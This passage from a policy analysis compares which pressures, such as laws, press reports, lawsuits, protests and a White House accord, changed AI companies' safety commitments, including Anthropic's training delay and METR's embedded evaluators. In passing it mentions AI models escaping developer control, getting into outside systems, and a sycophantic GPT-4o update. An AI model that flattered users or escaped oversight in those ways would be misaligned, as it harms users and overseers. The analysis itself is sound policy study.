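Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

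METR published its November reports even though they were embarrassing for Anthropic, which partly answers the complaint about independence but not the one about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but METR can only publish its findings. Karpf (2026) replies to Amodei in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

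Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, points out in a personal capacity that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies also rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could prove true or false. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that a model that passes them is safe.

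### The White House Accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. According to Anthropic, one of the signatories, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

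Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had now agreed to deadlines. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards exist.

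The Accord added little to what Anthropic had already promised. An auditor who visits occasionally and reports privately to the company would fit Anthropic's description of the Accord, but would fall well short of the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September.

The Accord mattered more for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which had made no specific promise about pacing on 12 September and now had one with a date. It also covered companies whose leaders had not joined the September endorsements. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down two days before Amodei's essay, as Parekh (2026) notes in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

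Although the pledges were voluntary, the administration may also have had leverage over the companies. Parekh recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, then restricted access to OpenAI's too. That would have given companies good reason to sign. There is moderate evidence that the White House got the three rivals to promise outside auditors, since they had not done so when Amodei asked. Neither deadline had passed by early December, so it was too soon to say whether any of them would keep the promise.

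The White House also started on the last step of Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praises the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

OpenAI's best-documented slowdown came in August, before the pledges. Cotra noted on 25 September that Anthropic, which had not joined that pause, had also reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. METR has tested OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring AI agents but lists that work without a date, so it can't be credited to the September endorsement. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI "also wants to pace". OpenAI is not publicly known to have hosted a permanent team like METR's at Anthropic.

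The only documented step for Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI is their parent companies' agreement to the White House dates. Either could have slowed some work without announcing it, but an unannounced slowdown would not reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down too.

This is a disappointing early result for Amodei's "race to the top". He repeats in the November essay that recruitment drives it, and says that rivals "almost without fail" take more interest in a practice once a few recruits say it is why they chose Anthropic. Some safety research may spread this way, but Anthropic's rivals committed to outside auditors only after the government became involved.

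### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Amodei announced several new measures in the same essay. The largest was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both. Smaller-scale research continues. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

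Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to ensure that safety measures keep up with development.

The third measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step towards a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. RogerDearnaley, a reader of the essay, says in the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

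Anthropic took these steps nine months after dropping its pause commitment, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But Anthropic set the new standard itself and will decide when it has met that standard.

Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the delay. The evidence for any particular outside trigger is weak. METR had reported Anthropic's acceleration a few weeks earlier, and Lotz notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for new restrictions were growing. But Amodei named neither METR's report nor the political situation as the reason, and he had been arguing for pacing since September.

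Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR's team is well placed to find out whether the delay was real.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared, though the essay may not have been the cause. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion.

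### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI development speeds up as AI does more of the research. The forecasters run the model with and without a given policy and compare how soon AI reaches a milestone. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the results cover a wide range, and the group reports the median.

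The number is probably so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but not its research. If its researchers spend the extra weeks finding better training methods, the model they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and assumes that six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would add up to 84 days if all research stopped during each one, but Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) allow for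 this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate a delay of 37 days.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
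| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Amodei wants the law to require the longer waits, but Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day one. Lifland's figures for that wait are based on it staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which is optimistic because Anthropic calls it an experiment. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

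These numbers also don't account for the stated purpose of the training delay. Six weeks of security work could stop someone from stealing a model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But if the forecasters are right, Anthropic probably also loses less of its lead from the delay than Amodei suggests, because the research that keeps dangerous capabilities nearly on schedule also helps the company keep pace with its rivals.

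Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The antitrust suit

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies that slow down together face a legal risk that a company slowing down alone does not. On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs allege the leaders' public support for pacing was an illegal agreement.

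Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit gives companies a reason to act separately, and Anthropic described its November measures as "voluntary and unilateral". This wording is weak evidence that the suit influenced the measures, because Amodei had already warned on 12 September that coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and Anthropic had promised before the suit to admit evaluators on its own.

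### The leaked bill

Amodei's plan also depended on Congress. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended the model.

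Critics compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

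The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that the draft's wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. There is moderate evidence that the backlash caused this promise. It came within four days and included an awkward admission, but Anthropic might have revised the draft anyway, since it was still circulating.

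In his November essay, Amodei took a stronger position than the leaked draft on several of the disputed points. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that outside testers should need a government licence. He also wanted the government to be able to use an administrative process to block dangerous training inside a company as well as public releases. The critics may have influenced all of this, but only the promise to rewrite the section on state laws is clearly linked to their criticism.

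## Which pressures worked: the cases compared with campaigns that changed nothing

As far as the public record shows, the largest campaigns to stop or slow AI development have not caused any leading developer to change a safety commitment. Pressure has worked most reliably when it came from someone who could withhold something a company needed, such as a state's consent or a place in an app store. In many of the other successful cases, the company gave up little.

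### Campaigns with no documented effect

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of existing products. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people had signed by September.

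No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing plans. Musk launched xAI that July.

The letter may have had more effect on governments. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The evidence is weak, because the institute was crediting its own campaign and ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have drawn politicians' attention anyway. Anthropic published the first pause commitment almost exactly six months after the letter, but it promised to pause only if its own safeguards weren't ready. METR's proposal for such policies explains that commitment better than the letter does.

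The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could outthink all of humanity, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the institute's polling found that the public generally agreed. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

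None of those companies stopped. OpenAI published an update in November that discussed the safety of superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but no public evidence links the update to the statement. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. The statement may have made that idea more familiar in Congress, though the Hugging Face breach was a much more recent reason to propose it.

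The hunger strikes of September 2025 involved only three people. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and called on its managers and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately (The SF Standard, 2025). He told Futurism that if Dario Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London with another protester. Trazzi wanted a smaller concession, a public statement that Google DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major company did too.

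Neither company is known to have changed a policy in response. But in January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing, and he answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Stop The AI Race (2026), which organized a protest march two months later, announced that he had "taken the first step" and that it was now Musk, Altman and Amodei's turn. Hassabis was giving an opinion rather than making a commitment, and the evidence that the strike influenced him is weak because he said in the same answer that he was already on record with similar views.

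Dozens of people joined the march, according to *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). By that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause. The protesters got something close to what they had asked for, but a company could accept that demand without slowing down.

About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic on the day it went public in November 2026, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). A few days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike there. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he had eight conditions and would stop if any one of them was met. The most ambitious was for Anthropic to halt all its AI work and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. The least demanding was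 for every product to carry a warning headed "AI might kill everyone".

On the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that the delay met none of his conditions and that he was still fasting two days later. A list of protests and company decisions would therefore make the strike look more successful than it was.

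### The cases side by side

The table lists each main change with the pressure that most plausibly caused it. "Stronger" means the company promised or did more for safety. OpenAI's restructuring is compared with the company's own plan, since the final structure gave the nonprofit less power than it had before. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators appears twice because people have proposed two triggers for it.

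| Lever and trigger | Change | Direction | Time from trigger to change | Evidence | In place in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: SB 53 | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework | Stronger | About 3 months | Strong | Yes |
| Law: SB 53 | OpenAI expands its whistleblowing policy | Stronger | 3–4 months | Moderate | Yes |
| Law: EU code | xAI finishes its safety framework | Stronger | 3 weeks after signing | Weak | Yes |
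| Law: EU code | Google adds manipulation to its framework | Stronger | 2 months | Weak | No known reversal |
| Government request: Seoul summit | Six companies publish frameworks | Stronger | 9 months | Moderate | Yes, but Meta weakened its own |
| Government request: White House Accord | OpenAI, Google and SpaceX promise outside auditors | Stronger | Deadlines set after 2 months | Moderate | Not yet due |
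| Official approval: attorneys general | OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control | Stronger | 7 months | Moderate | Yes, with reduced powers |
| Official approval: attorneys general | OpenAI accepts conditions on its restructuring | Stronger | 1 year | Strong | Mostly |
| Official approval: bankruptcy court | Character.AI keeps minors' data out of its sale | Stronger | Under 3 weeks | Moderate | Awaiting the court |
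| Lawsuit: Raine family | OpenAI adds parental controls | Stronger | 34 days | Moderate | Yes |
| Lawsuit: Raine family | OpenAI predicts users' ages | Stronger | 5 months | Weak | Yes |
| Lawsuits: Setzer family and others | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Stronger | 1 year | Moderate | Yes, but the app is being sold |
| Market access: Apple | xAI tightens the Grok app | Stronger | Weeks | Strong | Partly |
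| Market access: official threats, then country blocks | X restricts Grok's images twice | Stronger | 3–4 days each time | Moderate | Partly |
| Market access: Philippine block | xAI promises to remove some tools | Stronger | 5 days | Moderate | Unclear |
| Staff: Maven letter, 2018 | Google leaves Maven and rules out weapons | Stronger | 2 months | Strong | No, pledge dropped in 2025 |
| Staff: OpenAI letter, 2023 | OpenAI reinstates Altman | Weaker | Days | Moderate | Yes |
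| Resignation: Coxon | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | Stronger | 4 days | Weak | Yes |
| Press: Vox | OpenAI frees former staff to criticise it | Stronger | 6 days | Strong | Yes |
| Press: CNBC | OpenAI eases limits on former staff's share sales | Stronger | 1 week | Moderate | Until at least late 2024 |
| Press: Vox | OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy | Stronger | 5 months | Moderate | Yes |
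| Press: Reuters | Meta deletes rules allowing romantic chats with children | Stronger | Under 2 weeks | Strong | Yes |
| Press: Reuters | Meta restricts teenagers' chats | Stronger | 15 days | Strong | Yes, and tightened |
| Press: Reuters | OpenAI promises a framework for reporting incidents | Stronger | Days | Moderate | Unclear |
| Incident: flattering GPT-4o | OpenAI adds checks before launches | Stronger | 8 days | Moderate | Mostly |
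| Incident: Hugging Face | OpenAI stops risky research runs | Stronger | At once | Strong | No, resumed with controls |
| Incident: Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses other training | Stronger | About 2 weeks at most | Moderate | No, ended after 2 weeks |
| Incident: Hugging Face | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | Stronger | 2 months | Moderate | Yes |
| OpenAI's own test result | OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Stronger | 1 day | Strong | No, released with safeguards |
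| Rivals | Google, Meta and OpenAI loosen safeguards in response to rivals' models | Weaker | 4–6 months | Weak | Yes |
| Rivals | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Weaker | No single trigger | Moderate | Yes |
| Rivals | Google drops its weapons pledge | Weaker | No single trigger | Moderate | Yes |
| Users | OpenAI withdraws a flattering update | Stronger | 4 days | Strong | Partly |
| Users | OpenAI restores GPT-4o | Weaker | 1 day | Strong | No, removed after 6 months |
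| Users and staff | OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract | Stronger | 3 days | Moderate | No known reversal |
| None known | OpenAI deletes its ban on military uses | Weaker | – | Weak | Yes |
| None known | Anthropic delays training | Stronger | – | Weak | Yes |

### How often each lever worked

The next table ranks the types of pressure by how often a change followed. The last column counts attempts with no documented result and leaves out any still under way, such as California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach and Callender's strike.

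| Lever | Changes with strong or moderate evidence | Changes with weak evidence | No documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Market access | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Press reports | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Users | 3 (one weaker) | 0 | 1 |
| Lawsuits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rivals | 2 (both weaker) | 1 (weaker) | 2 |
| Laws | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Incidents | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Government requests | 2 | 0 | 2 |
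| Staff campaigns | 2 (one weaker) | 0 | 4 |
| Resignations | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside campaigns | 0 | 0 | 6 |

These are small numbers, and some of the failures are easier to find than others. They should not be read as probabilities.

**Official approval.** In all three cases, a company wanted to complete a transaction that officials could delay or oppose. The main limitation of this pressure is that it depends on such a transaction, since a company doesn't usually need permission to rewrite its safety framework. It is also uncertain how well the results will last. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. OpenAI released that filing a month after its agreement with the attorneys general, but the filing covers 2024, so it is poor evidence that the agreement failed.

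Apple's threat is the clearest case of pressure through market access. X first restricted Grok before any country had blocked it, so official threats may have been enough. The images kept appearing afterwards, so this kind of pressure has been better at getting promises than results.

**Press reports** had more successes than any other kind of pressure, but the count of two failures is surely too low, because newspapers criticise AI companies constantly and nobody has counted the articles that changed nothing. The two failures are Fortune's report that OpenAI had not provided the computing power it promised for safety research, and the months of stories about Grok's images in 2025. One of the successes, the story about OpenAI's exit terms, also depended on insiders.

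**Users and large customers.** Companies responded fastest to users, in both directions, though OpenAI ignored their protests when it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Pentagon is the only large customer known to have directly demanded a change to safety commitments, and Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions.

**Lawsuits.** The Raine case seems to have led OpenAI to introduce parental controls sooner. The cases against Character.AI helped bring about changes, along with press reports and questions from regulators. Musk's suit against OpenAI did not produce a change. No lawsuit by itself is known to have made a company adopt a protection it was not already considering.

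**Laws and government requests.** SB 53 led companies to write documents they probably would not have written otherwise, and OpenAI published its own compliance framework in May 2026, after Anthropic. The three failures are the Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI and Google. Counting complaints can slightly understate a law's effect, because most companies may comply without anyone complaining. Requests without legal force worked when they set a date and asked for something visible, as at Seoul and the White House. The Bletchley promise of early access for testers and the senators' questions about computing power achieved much less.

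OpenAI acted after its own incidents, but Anthropic and Meta are not known to have paused training after their models got into outside systems. OpenAI said nothing about the German wiki incident until Reuters reported it. Campaigners can't plan incidents, but they can prepare a demand to make when the next one happens.

**Staff campaigns and resignations.** Google's workers won their campaign in 2018, and OpenAI's staff, with help from investors, got Altman back in 2023. The Microsoft headset letter, the Google protests over Israel, the Google DeepMind letter on military work, and *Pacing the Frontier* all failed. The "Right to Warn" letter and the 2026 letter on the Pentagon's demands had partial results. The departures of Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Caitlin Kalinowski produced no documented change. Departures have been more useful when they gave journalists evidence, as Daniel Kokotajlo's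 did when he refused OpenAI's exit terms.

Of the pressures that changed safety commitments, only competition has always weakened them. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause, and the other companies did not follow Anthropic on evaluators until the White House asked for auditors.

**Outside campaigns.** The letter, the statement, the 2025 strikes and the two protests failed, as did the British parliamentarians' letter to Google. Campaigners did better when they could persuade someone with more power. The opponents of OpenAI's restructuring supplied arguments to two attorneys general, and three senators wrote to Apple, which, unlike them, could remove Grok from phones. Trazzi has since tried something similar, calling on San Francisco's mayor to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

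### The ranking without the weakly evidenced cases

The top two pressures keep their ranks when the weakly evidenced changes are excluded. Laws fall the furthest, from four changes in seven attempts, the same rate as incidents, to two in five, which is below the rate for government requests with no legal force. Lawsuits fall slightly behind press reports and pressure from users, and resignations are left with no successes.

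Counting only the eleven changes with strong evidence, press reports account for the most, with three. Pressure from users accounts for two, one of which weakened safety. Laws, official approval, market access, staff campaigns and incidents account for one each. The change attributed to an incident is OpenAI's restriction of Astra after its own tests. Lawsuits, government requests and rivals account for none.

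This stricter ranking partly reflects how easy each cause is to prove. A reporter's question and a deleted paragraph are easy to connect, whereas a law or a competitor affects a company over months, alongside other pressures. Rivals may therefore matter a good deal even if no memo records their influence. The high rank of official approval is more reliable, because there are few such reviews and one that failed would be hard to overlook.

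### Three explanations

**Someone controls a thing the company needs.** This explains the cases involving the attorneys general, Apple, the bankruptcy court and the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave together. The explanation is only meaningful if it excludes vague kinds of control, such as a newspaper's influence over a company's reputation. With that limit, it accounts poorly for Meta's deletion of its rules, because Reuters could not withhold anything from Meta. It accounts even less well for the Pentagon case, because Anthropic refused even though it stood to lose contracts the Pentagon controlled. As far as anyone knows, outside control also did not cause OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach.

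**Pressure may work when the demand is specific and easy to meet.** The best evidence is that OpenAI gave up its exit terms but never provided the computing power it had promised, which would have cost much more. But Google's withdrawal from Maven and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors were both expensive concessions. Some demands that looked easy to meet also failed. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up two limits that existed only in a contract. Callender's warning would take little work to add, and TechSpot notes that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that AI could kill everyone. A company may still find a warning embarrassing or a clause important, so how easy a demand is to meet depends on more than money.

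Documents that make denial impossible seem to help journalists get an answer quickly, but they don't explain much outside the press cases. Meta's rulebook and OpenAI's signed contracts fit this pattern well, although Altman apologised for the exit terms before Vox published the contracts. Anyone could see Grok's images on X, yet the company did little for months. OpenAI's awkward admission about its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex also led to no known change.

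Of the three explanations, control over something the company needed best explains the burdensome concessions, while the fast ones are best explained by how easy the demands were to meet. Google's staff in 2018 had skills the company needed, and the families suing Character.AI threatened its finances. The main exceptions are OpenAI's training pauses, which were burdensome but which no outsider is known to have forced. The demands that were easy to meet were often also specific and well documented, and there are too few cases to separate these explanations cleanly.

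### Boycotts and self-regulation in other industries

Studies of corporate campaigns outside AI have larger samples than AI can yet provide. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines why some companies concede to boycotts. Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in his sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage and when their reputation had recently declined. Earlier falls in sales made no significant difference.

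A second study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), examined what makes a boycott disruptive. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more press coverage but did not directly lower the target's share price. Companies with spare resources suffered less in the market. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that the sample covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and that about 25% of the boycotts led to a concession. The average share price fell 0.5% after the announcement and 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

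Both success rates are probably too high for campaigns in general, because the sample included only boycotts covered by a major newspaper. The same problem affects the AI cases. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King has more recently suggested that companies might do well to "wait it out", since the public moves on to the next controversy so quickly.

King's results fit Meta's and OpenAI's quick responses to the press, but they are less useful for judging demands to pause. His examples include a Toyota advertisement that the company could withdraw in a day, whereas a pause interrupts an AI company's main business. OpenAI also has no public share price that could fall, and Anthropic has had one only since November 2026.

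Companies can respond to a boycott without conceding anything. McDonnell and King's *Keeping Up Appearances* studies how companies boycotted in the same years responded by publicising their good works. A new safety post after a campaign, such as OpenAI's update of November 2025, therefore doesn't necessarily mean the campaign succeeded.

*Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon, 2016) comes closest to the pattern in the AI cases. It compared combinations of conditions in corporate campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s and found several routes to success, so no single condition was necessary. Widespread protest helped activists when the target was highly visible and they also had state support or heavy press attention. The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring had all of these advantages. The 2023 pause letter had a visible target and plenty of press, but no official ready to enforce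 its demand.

Companies don't always keep their promises to regulate themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked when those that promised to police themselves did so. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

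The finding about surveillance probably applies best to AI companies. Regulators could inspect a factory and measure what came out of it, but outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company has followed its framework. METR's team at Anthropic may reduce that problem, though it can't impose penalties. xAI resembles the poor compliers, given its late framework and its dispute over the honesty limit.

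The finding about threats is harder to apply. Anthropic made its pause commitment without any threat of punishment and still dropped it. But competition was one of its reasons for dropping it, and a factory that cuts its pollution rarely has to worry that a rival will build something more dangerous in the meantime.
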